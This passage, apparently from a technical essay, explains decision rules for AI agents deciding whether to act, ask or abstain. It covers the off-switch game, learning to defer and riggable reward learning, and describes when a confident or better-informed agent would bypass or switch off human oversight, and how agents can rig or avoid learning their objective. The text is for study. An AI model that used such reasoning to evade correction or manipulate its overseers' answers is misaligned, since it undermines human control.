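| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Going straight across has the best average outcome, and staying put has the best worst case. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same objective. Going straight across has a regret of 22 if the terrain is harmful, because staying put would have been worth 0. The longer route has the smallest maximum regret, 4.

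*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies the worst-case rule and minimax regret to whole policies. If V(π, r) is the value of policy π under reward r, the worst-case rule picks the π that maximises the minimum of V(π, r) over all feasible rewards. Minimax regret picks the π that minimises the maximum of V*(r) − V(π, r) over the same rewards, where V*(r) is the best value any policy achieves under r. Both rules need a set of feasible rewards, such as one defined by upper and lower bounds on each reward, but no probabilities. If the smallest maximum regret is 4, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 4 under any reward in the set.

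Averaging can make the robot too bold when little evidence supports its probabilities. Alice's reward didn't change the robot's probabilities about lava, so the 0.9 is only its starting assumption. The longer route has the better average if that probability is below about 0.83, so a modest error in the assumption could send the robot across the lava. Averaging can also make the robot too timid. If it moves 1% of its belief from the harmless candidate to one in which each square carries a penalty of 1,000, staying put becomes the best choice, even if no evidence supports that 1%.

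The worst-case rule gives up a possible gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The rule usually makes the robot too cautious, but it can make the robot reckless because of how the objectives are written. If 30 is added to every value in the harmful column, staying put is still the best route under that objective, by the same margins, but the worst cases become 8 for going straight across, 6 for the longer route and 0 for staying put. The worst-case rule then sends the robot straight across, while the other two rules give the same choices as before.

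For this reason, worst-case planning needs a common reference point. One option is to give the robot's starting position the same value under every candidate. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by using the average features of behaviour in training as the reference, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

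Minimax regret penalises missed opportunities as well as losses, so a large possible gain can lead it to choose too risky an action. Suppose we add a candidate objective in which each unfamiliar square is worth +10. Under that candidate, going straight across is worth 50, the longer route 16 and staying put 0. The largest regrets for these options are then 22, 34 and 50 respectively, so the rule picks the route straight across. It would do so even if the added candidate had only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. All three rules also depend on how the agent scales the objectives against each other, as averaging did in the rating example.

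Regan and Boutilier compared the two cautious rules on small random problems and on a simulated task of sharing computing resources between servers. After each answer from a simulated user, they computed a policy and measured its shortfall under the true reward. The regret-based policies came much closer to optimal, though part of the gap arose because the procedures asked different questions. In the server task, the regret-based procedure asked about only 12% of the possible rewards, compared with 68% for the worst-case procedure. In the random problems, it found a provably optimal policy while about 68% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the bounds. An agent can therefore leave much of a specification open if the same policy is optimal under all the remaining candidates. However, computing minimax regret exactly was feasible only for small problems.

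Regret can also guide training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is rarely anywhere else, a policy that ignores it and runs to the corner loses so little reward on average that it is nearly optimal. Training on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward puts the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it. The paper proves that sufficiently good training of this kind prevents the failure, though in its experiments existing methods reduced the failure but did not always eliminate it. The paper compares regret across environments and assumes that the trainer has the correct reward for each, so the result does not help when the reward itself is in doubt.

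Cautious rules need a restricted set of candidate rewards. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), if any reward function is possible, no policy can rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restricts the set to rewards that have a given correlation with the written one, measured over the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The worst case is then the written reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the penalty matters more when the correlation is weaker. The method had better worst-case returns than an earlier penalty-based method in five simulated environments. However, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be in a situation that the reference policy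 never visits, so lava and gold would again look equally dangerous there.

### When the principal has no ranking

Each candidate objective so far ranks every pair of outcomes, and the agent does not know which candidate is right. But a principal's own preferences may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book her a week away. She has looked at a mountain cabin and a city flat and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. The cabin's owner then takes £20 off. She prefers the cabin at the new price to the old one, but she still does not prefer it to the flat, so she was not indifferent.

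Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls this pattern the mark of incommensurability. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), argues that such cases are vague, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. A more ordinary explanation is that the user has a ranking but has not yet worked it out. The question "which do you prefer?" already has an answer only if this last explanation is correct.

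No single scale can represent her preferences if they are incomplete. If the cabin and the flat had equal scores, the discount would put the cabin ahead. Two scales can represent them. The cabin scores 7 and the flat 5 on a scale that emphasises quiet, and the cabin scores 5 and the flat 7 on one that emphasises company. The discount adds 0.5 to the cabin on both. If she prefers one option to another only when it scores higher on both scales, the cheaper cabin beats the original, but neither version of the cabin beats the flat or loses to it.

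Both scales describe the user, whereas the robot assumed that only one of its candidate objectives was right and that information could eliminate the others. Averaging the two scales gives the cheaper cabin 6.5 and the flat 6, a ranking the user does not have.

If the assistant asks, she may still say "the flat" to be polite or to end the conversation. An assistant that takes this as evidence of a settled preference will discard the scale that emphasises quiet, and will book cities for her from then on. It would do better to record her answer as a decision about this trip.

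The assistant could instead choose any undominated option, meaning one that she does not rank below another available option. It would rule out the cabin at the old price and book either the cheaper cabin or the flat. This takes none of her attention, and her own preferences give her no reason to object to the result. But a series of such choices can go wrong. After booking the cheaper cabin, the assistant could swap it for the flat, and later swap the flat for the cabin at its old price. She ranks neither option above the other in either swap, yet she ends up paying £20 more for the same cabin. The assistant can avoid this by never accepting an option that she ranks below one it has already given up. It should also avoid always breaking ties the same way, because where she spends her holidays would then depend on its habits.

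Helping her form a view takes more time. The assistant could describe a typical day in each place, or suggest a weekend in one of them first. Chang argues in later work that a person facing options on a par can give herself a reason to choose one by committing to it. On that account, the assistant is helping to create a preference, and what it mentions first may affect which one she forms. I think this is worth the time for a choice that recurs or matters a great deal, such as where to live, but hardly for one week's holiday.

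Returning the choice to the user is a form of deferring. She may pick as arbitrarily as the assistant would have, so her existing preferences give no reason to expect a better outcome, but she gains a decision that is her own. This matters more for a medical treatment or a career than for a hotel room, and a user who cannot rank the options may still consider the choice important.

The assistant often cannot tell at first whether she has no ranking or just needs more information. It can ask whether learning anything more would settle the choice. If she wants to know whether the cabin has heating, the assistant can look it up. If she knows all she wants to know and a discount makes no difference, asking her again which she prefers is unlikely to help.

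## Calculating whether to act, ask or abstain

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does next. The user choosing between the cabin and the flat had no such answer to give, but the user with the folder of old files probably does, because she knows whether she keeps other copies. The agent would delete the files if she said she had copies and leave them alone if she said she didn't.

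### The price of a question

To decide, the agent compares the value of its best action now, the value of abstaining and the value of asking. To value a question, it works out the best thing to do after each possible answer, averages the results according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts the query cost. This cost covers delay, attention and interruption, in the same units as the outcomes. With U for the value to the user and c for the query cost,

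value of asking = Σ P(answer) × max E[U | answer] − c

The maximum is over everything the agent could do once it has the answer, including nothing.

In the folder example, deleting the files now is worth −11 on average and abstaining is worth 0. Suppose the user always knows whether she has other copies and answers truthfully. With probability 0.9 she says she does, and the agent deletes the files for a gain of 10. With probability 0.1 she says she doesn't, and the agent leaves them alone. Asking is therefore worth 9 − c, where c is the loss from having to ask, so the agent should ask if c is less than 9.

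The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it, ignoring any loss from asking. It is 9 here because the agent can do no better than abstain without an answer. If losing the only copies had a value of −20 instead of −200, deleting the files without asking would be worth 7, and an answer would add only 2.

| Chance that all are spare | Loss if some are not | Act now | Abstain | Ask | Ask if it costs less than |
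|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | −11 | 0 | 9 − c | 9 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 9 − c | 2 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − c | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 200 | −189.5 | 0 | 0.5 − c | 0.5 |

The last column follows a pattern. If p is the chance that all the files are spare, g is the gain from deleting them if they are, and L is the loss if they are not, then acting is worth pg − (1 − p)L and asking is worth pg − c. Asking beats acting if c is below (1 − p)L, the expected loss that the question prevents. It beats abstaining if c is below pg, the expected gain that the question makes possible. The value of information is the smaller of these two amounts.

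The agent should abstain when the likely gain is too small to justify either the risk of acting or the interruption of asking. In the last row, the files are probably not spare, so the loss of 1 from asking would outweigh the 0.5 it could gain. Abstaining can also be best because asking is too disruptive. If the agent could reach the user only by waking her, a loss of 12, it should leave the folder alone in the first row but delete the files without asking in the second. A more disruptive question therefore doesn't always make the agent more cautious, because the agent falls back on whatever it would have done without an answer.

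With a loss of 20 and a penalty of 1 for asking, the agent should abstain when p is below 0.1, act when p is above 0.95 and ask in between. The question is worth most, about 6.7, when p is two-thirds, because acting and abstaining are then equally good. At p = 0.5 the agent is less sure about the files, but the question is worth only 5, because its value depends on how much the doubt affects the decision.

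In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked her whether she wanted one, or did nothing. Asking was less useful than acting when she wanted help, but it annoyed her less when she didn't. LookOut therefore had two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

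The thresholds in Horvitz's analysis depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system needs a higher probability before it acts. The threshold is lower when she is in a hurry, because failing to help her then does more harm. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

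### Alternatives that make a question less valuable

When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it also did less, opening the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing. In the file example, the agent can similarly move the files to the holding folder. This is worth 6 if they are all spare and stay there for good, and 0 otherwise, so at a 0.9 chance of spare copies it is worth 5.4. With the loss at 200, the value of asking stays at 9 − c, but the agent now has a better alternative than abstaining, so asking is the best choice only if c is less than 3.6.

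The agent may be able to find the answer without asking the user. Suppose searching her backup disk lowers utility by 0.1, asking her lowers it by 1, and the search finds copies of everything in 45% of cases. Searching first then avoids an average loss of 0.45 from asking, in exchange for a loss of 0.1 from searching. The agent still has to ask in the other 55% of cases, because failing to find copies does not show that none exist.

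One answer can also settle several decisions. In the third row of the table, the answer is worth only 0.2 for a single folder, which doesn't justify the penalty of 1 for asking. If 20 such folders all depend on whether one backup disk works, the answer is worth 4, and the user still has to deal with only one question. An agent that evaluated each folder separately would never ask.

These calculations need a probability, and an agent may not have a good one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that classical decision theory usually assumes an explicit model of the environment, which language-model agents generally lack. In their tests on four models, the confidence that agents stated did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. But an agent does not always need a precise probability. With a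 loss of 20 and a penalty of 1 for asking, it should ask at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.9.

### A robot with an off switch

An agent that asks a person a question stays in control and could ignore the answer. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines whether an agent would choose to give a person the final decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

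| Robot's move | Value if the human would stop the robot | Value if the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In "The Off-Switch Game", a robot whose only aim is to maximise value for the human can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. The robot is uncertain about U, the action's value to the human. Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who lets the robot proceed if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

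The proof compares waiting with each alternative. If the robot waits, the human receives U whenever it is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. Compared with acting directly, this removes the harmful cases, so the gain is the average size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Compared with switching off, it adds the beneficial cases, so the gain is the average benefit multiplied by its probability. Neither amount can be negative. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the smaller of the two:

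Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

This is the same result as in the folder example, where U took only two values, +10 and −L, and the value of information was the smaller of pg and (1 − p)L.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their argument to a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out I. J. Good's 1967 version. Whatever the agent learns, it can still take the action it would have taken without learning anything. So given any answer it might get, its best action is at least as good as its original choice. This also holds on average across the answers, so the agent cannot expect to lose by learning first. In the off-switch game, the human's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative. That is all the robot needs to know to choose between the action and doing nothing, so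 letting her decide is as good as learning the answer and deciding for itself.

Neth stresses that deferring is still not the same as learning, because a robot that has deferred cannot disregard the answer. The difference has no effect here, since the robot has no reason to overrule a human who is always right, but it becomes important when the human can make mistakes, as the next section explains.

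The robot's incentive to wait depends on the connection between the human's decision and U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting would never be better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of U has no incentive to wait either, even with a rational human. It expects her to make the same choice it would, so waiting and deciding for itself are equally good.

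Neth illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks her to decide, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 18. If Rob is more confident, with values from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. He should still defer, but he gains only 0.5 from it instead of 8.

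The benefit shrinks in the same way when the robot's belief follows a normal distribution. For a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, a reliable human adds

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ))

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the standard normal cumulative probability. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the action has about a 31% chance of being harmful, and the human adds about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2%, and she adds about 0.004. The theorem holds in both cases because the human's attention is free. If each proposal cost her 0.01, the second robot would do better to act without consulting her. A confident robot therefore has little reason to preserve its off switch, and a small cost is enough to remove it.

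The result also depends on several other assumptions. Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information, because evidence can mislead. He also argues that a real agent should have some doubt about its own updating, since exact updating is often computationally intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is the only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

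The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes this assumption and shows that a robot with private information may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, a robot might detect that a disk is about to fail and start copying its files. Its user, who sees only an unexplained copying job, would sensibly stop it.

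### Why more doubt is not always better

Doubt gives a robot a reason to keep its off switch, so a designer might be tempted to build in more doubt than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer who makes a robot for a customer she has not met. She knows how preferences vary among customers, and the robot receives a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. She can program the robot to treat this signal as noisier than it is.

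More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait for the customer. But customers got the most value on average when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the signal justified. Uncertainty beyond that point reduced the value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

When the user can only approve or reject what a robot proposes, the robot's usefulness depends on how well it chooses its proposal. Suppose a robot can tidy a folder in several ways. One is worth 10 to the user, and she would reject the others, which gives a value of 0. The robot has evidence that identifies the right plan 90% of the time. If it proposes the plan its evidence favors, the result is worth 9 on average. If it ignores the evidence and picks at random, the average falls to 5 with two possible plans and 1 with ten. The user's veto protects her files in every case, but she gets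 less useful work from a robot that ignores its evidence.

Exaggerated doubt also leads to unnecessary questions. In the third row of the folder table, a question is worth 0.2. An agent that treats the 0.99 chance of spare copies as 0.9 will value the same question at 2. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the agent will ask every time and do 0.8 worse than if it had deleted the files at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an underconfident agent is ineffective and an overconfident one is hard to correct. A later section covers agents that are confident in the wrong goal.

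### A fixed penalty or a fallible expert

Machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler version of this decision since at least 1970, when Chow analysed classifiers that can decline to answer. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each case, such as labelling an X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label, and always c for abstaining. Chow's rule, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives in a general form, is to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c.

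With two labels, the classifier abstains if the probability of either label lies between c, the cost of abstaining, and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if one label has a probability above 0.8. It gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96. If c were more than 0.5, the classifier would never abstain, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

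Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, whatever happens to the case afterwards. But if the case goes to a radiologist, she may also get it wrong, and she will find some cases harder than others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) penalizes the system for the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. If the penalty for handing over a case is constant, the problem reduces to Chow's.

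They prove that the best system hands over a case exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. If consulting the expert has a cost, the classifier should defer when its expected error is higher than the expert's plus that cost. The table applies both rules to four invented X-rays, with c = 0.2 for Chow's rule and a query cost of 0.05 for deferring.

| X-ray | Classifier's chance of error | Expert's chance of error | Chow's rule | Deferring to the expert |
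|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too blurred for anyone to read | 0.45 | 0.45 | Abstain | Classifier decides |
| Shows a rare condition | 0.25 | 0.05 | Abstain | Expert decides |
| Depends on the patient's history | 0.15 | 0.02 | Classifier decides | Expert decides |
| Clear and typical | 0.03 | 0.02 | Classifier decides | Classifier decides |

The classifier is least certain about the blurred X-ray, but the expert can't read it either, so handing it over would add a penalty of 0.05 without reducing errors. The classifier is fairly confident about the X-ray that depends on the patient's history, but the expert is much more likely to be right because she has read the notes. A system that always handed over its most uncertain cases would waste her time on the blurred image.

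The deferral rule lets the classifier decide the blurred case, even though the classifier is wrong 45% of the time, because the rule compares only the classifier and the expert. If the hospital can abstain and take a new X-ray at a loss of 0.2, abstaining is better than using either the classifier, with an expected loss of 0.45, or the expert, with a total loss of 0.50. An agent should therefore compare acting, deferring and abstaining together.

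The expert's abilities also affect what the classifier should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, where the expert classifies everyone in the larger group correctly. The classifier can draw only one straight boundary between the labels, so if it learns from everyone, it will probably fit neither group well. It does better if it specialises in the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. Developers who train the classifier first and decide afterwards when it should defer can miss this division of labour. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat deferring as an extra label that the system learns alongside the others, using past examples of the expert's decisions.

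The benefit of helping an agent also changes as a task goes on. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can have the same chance of failure even though a simple question would fix one and no help would fix the other. An agent that asks whenever its risk of failure passes a fixed threshold will treat both runs alike. A fixed threshold is the best rule only if the benefit of intervening rises steadily with the risk.

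### How people decide whether to ask

People face the same choice in ordinary conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people ask for clarification when they stand to lose a lot by acting at once. It measures that potential loss as expected regret, the average gap between the result of the action that looks best now and the result that full information would allow. This gap equals the value of a perfect answer.

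In the first experiment, 125 participants chose replies to questions in short scenarios. In one of them, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The participant could list everything, list only the soft drinks, list only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied whether the menu had two or four drinks of each kind, and whether the customer was equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one of them.

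When both kinds were equally likely, participants asked more often if the menu was long. If it was short, they listed everything more often instead, and the uncertainty made no detectable difference to how often they asked.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with a model in which a short list of the right kind is worth 1, a short list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. They estimated the effort from the participants' choices as 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. They estimated the chance that the customer wanted the less likely kind as 0.49 in the uncertain condition and 0.17 in the other. The bartender can either give the full list or list only the more likely kind, so his expected regret is the smaller of the effort and this chance.

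| What the customer wants | Expected regret, long menu | Expected regret, short menu |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind, about equally likely | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Almost certainly one kind | 0.17 | 0.11 |

With the short menu, expected regret is 0.11 in both conditions, so the model predicts no change in how often people ask. Listing four drinks takes so little effort that the bartender doesn't need to know what the customer wants. The model fitted people's choices better than versions that left out either the effort or the uncertainty. It missed some patterns, including people's tendency to choose the kind of drink that the scenario mentioned last.

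The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. Its 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to respond in various ways. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. The researchers also varied how serious a mistake would be, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

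Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but further uncertainty made almost no difference. The rating for acting directly fell by about 26 points with a little uncertainty and by another 8 with more. When mistakes had worse consequences, the rating for asking was about 4 points higher and the rating for acting about 7 points lower.

Participants didn't ask in strict proportion to expected regret. They were no more inclined to ask with three cabinets than with two, even though a random pick is wrong two-thirds of the time with three and half the time with two. This fits the act-ask-abstain rule if asking takes little effort, because it is then worth asking in both cases. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly suggest that people first use a soft threshold to judge whether they know enough to act, and only then choose between actions.

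Participants might also have a habit of asking about any ambiguous instruction, with little regard for the stakes. The small effect of serious mistakes on how often they asked is consistent with this. A direct test would make asking more burdensome, for example by adding time pressure, and see whether people asked less, but Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary this burden. They also fitted their model only to the first experiment, because they had no common scale for the effort of listing drinks and the harm of breaking down the wrong door.

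## When the person asked can err or be influenced

The user in the folder example always knew whether she had other copies of her files, and she always answered truthfully. A real user might approve the deletion without checking, or because she remembers a backup disk and doesn't know it failed last year.

### The price of a wrong yes

Suppose a question costs 1, and the user wrongly approves a fraction e of the harmful deletions. If the files are all spare, she says yes and the agent gains 10, as before. If some are the only copies, she stops the agent with probability 1 − e and lets it destroy them with probability e. The value of asking is then

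0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × e × 200 − 1 = 8 − 20e

Leaving the folder alone is worth 0, so asking is worse than abstaining if she wrongly approves more than 40% of harmful deletions. Deleting the files without asking is worth −11, so asking is better than that unless she wrongly approves more than 95% of harmful deletions.

The more serious the harm, the more reliable the person must be for asking to be better than holding back. If losing the only copies had a value of −1,000, asking would be worth 8 − 100e, and the limit would fall from 40% to 8%. Wrong refusals also matter, though less in this example. With the original stakes, if she also refused 10% of the safe deletions, asking would be worth 0.9 less, and the limit would fall from 40% to 35.5%.

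Asking and deferring also differ when answers are unreliable, which is why Neth's distinction between deferring and learning matters here. If e is 0.5, a yes raises the chance that the files are all spare from 90% to about 95%, but deletion is still worth about −1. An agent that asked can leave the files alone even if she approves, and it loses only the 1 subtracted for asking. An agent that deferred has to accept her decision, and its result averages −2. The best choice in this case is to leave the files alone without asking.

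### An off switch and an unreliable human

An agent that can disregard a human's approval can also disregard a refusal. In the off-switch game, a robot can choose to give up this freedom by proposing an action and waiting for a human to allow or stop it. If the human is always right, waiting is never the worse choice. The second theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covers a human who makes mistakes.

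They assume that she errs mostly when little is at stake. If an action is worth U to her, the probability that she allows it is

a(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/t))

where t measures how error-prone she is. With t at 1, she allows an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, and an action worth −5 less than 1% of the time. As t approaches 0, she becomes perfectly reliable. As t grows without limit, her decision approaches a coin toss.

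The theorem assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, is then

Δ = σ² × E[a′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here a′(U) is the slope of a(U), so its average measures how strongly her permission depends on the value of the action. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action it expected to be good or by allowing one it expected to be bad. The first term is the value her judgement adds, and the second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait when the first term is larger, which can happen only if the robot is uncertain enough and she is discerning enough.

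The theorem also holds for other smooth patterns of error. In the table, the human misjudges U by a normally distributed amount and allows the action if her estimate is above zero. The robot expects the action to be worth 1 in every row, and the figures are rounded.

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Standard deviation of her error | What her judgement adds | Loss if she overruled at random | Incentive to wait (Δ) |
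|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.27 |

The uncertain robot should wait for the human's decision even though she is unreliable, but the confident robot should act without waiting, because the action is usually good and she would stop it about 31% of the time. If the robot expected the action to be harmful and Δ were negative, it would switch itself off instead.

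Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the last row with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is very clear what the car should do, and the toddler could not understand a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one. They conclude that showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

The formula uses the robot's own estimates of its uncertainty and her reliability, so a robot that is wrongly sure of its objective would treat a competent adult much as the car treats the toddler. The next section discusses this problem.

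### When each side knows something different

Even a human who reasons perfectly can give a poor answer if she lacks information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* studies such a human and an agent that shares her goal completely. In its main example, she wants to delete some files. She can see whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent can't. Only the agent can see whether its code for the job is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

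| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always proposes the code and waits. On version 1.0, she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she stops it. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she allows it. The average over the four combinations is 1.

The agent and the person do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and proposes only modern code. She makes the same decisions as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0. She would have stopped it there for fear of a crash, though only modern code can cause one. The change raises the average to 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The agent bypasses her even though she is rational and they want the same thing.

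If the agent can first tell her which code it has, she can allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. More generally, the paper proves that if the agent can report everything it observes, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. By the same reasoning, if she can tell the agent everything she observes, there is an optimal arrangement in which it never defers.

Giving the agent more possible messages cannot lower the best average payoff that it and the person can achieve, but it can make the agent defer less if it still cannot report everything it observes. In one constructed game, the agent makes one of three possible observations, two of them rare and one common. With no way to communicate, it always defers. With two possible messages, it tells the person which rare observation it has made, and it acts alone on the common one. If each rare observation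 has a probability of 1%, the agent then defers only 2% of the time. A third message lets it report all three observations, and it can then always defer.

Giving the human better information can have a similar effect. In a variant of the file example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the agent waits with one kind of code and runs the other without asking, and the average rises from 1 to about 1.33.

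In these examples, a request for permission itself gives the human information. The human in the first example can infer that the code is modern, because the agent would have run legacy code without asking. The paper finds that when she ignores such clues, better information can still make the agent defer less, and giving her more information can even lower the average.

The paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. It also assumes that asking a question does not lower the payoffs, that there is only one round and that the payoffs capture what she wants. If she also values being consulted, an agent that maximises these payoffs may bypass her too often. The examples give designers a reason to have an agent report all the relevant facts it can before it asks, since deferring may still not be the better choice after a partial report.

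### When the agent can shape the answer

An agent that chooses whom to ask, and when, can influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective while acting on it. In its main example, a child adopts whichever career a parent recommends. A child who learns to want to be a banker can earn a reward of 10, but one who learns to want to be a doctor can earn only 1, because it is harder to succeed as a doctor. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother to get the higher reward. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing which parent to ask has already determined the career.

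Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. To test whether a process is riggable, they average the objectives the agent might end up with, weighting each by its probability under a given policy. The process is unriggable if every policy gives the same average, whatever the agent has seen so far, and riggable otherwise.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the average, but it determines the career when the parents disagree. Or suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that makes it want the other side to win instead. "White wins" and "black wins" remain equally likely to be its objective, so the process is unriggable.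 The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. If the parents always agree, the child's learning process has this property, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

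Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every objective it might have. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child adopts, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. In a simulation on a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues also found an agent that avoided learning. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided them, continued to treat the two careers as equally likely, and went for the banker's money, with an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the objective that either parent would have given, it earned −0.1, while the best available was 0.9.

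An agent clearing folders could behave similarly if it was trained to treat the user's approval as what makes a deletion good. It would gain by asking when she was busy or by calling the files "redundant", and these choices would raise e. If it instead treated her approval as evidence about the files, it would gain nothing from such tactics, because approval obtained this way is weak evidence of whether she has other copies.

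Armstrong and colleagues propose a safeguard that defines the objective by what would have happened without the agent's influence. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note in an hour could write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the note would have said had nobody switched the agent on, forging it achieves nothing. For the career example, they define the right objective as whatever the mother would say. In a simulation where the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Judged by the mother's answer, its policy had an average value of 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent with the safeguard.

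This protection makes the objective harder to correct later. Designers must settle in advance whose answer counts, and may have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Yet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed letting a person revise an incomplete objective at regular intervals. Designers who want to allow such revisions need another way to limit the agent's influence, such as fixing in advance who makes them and when.

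### How carefully people check

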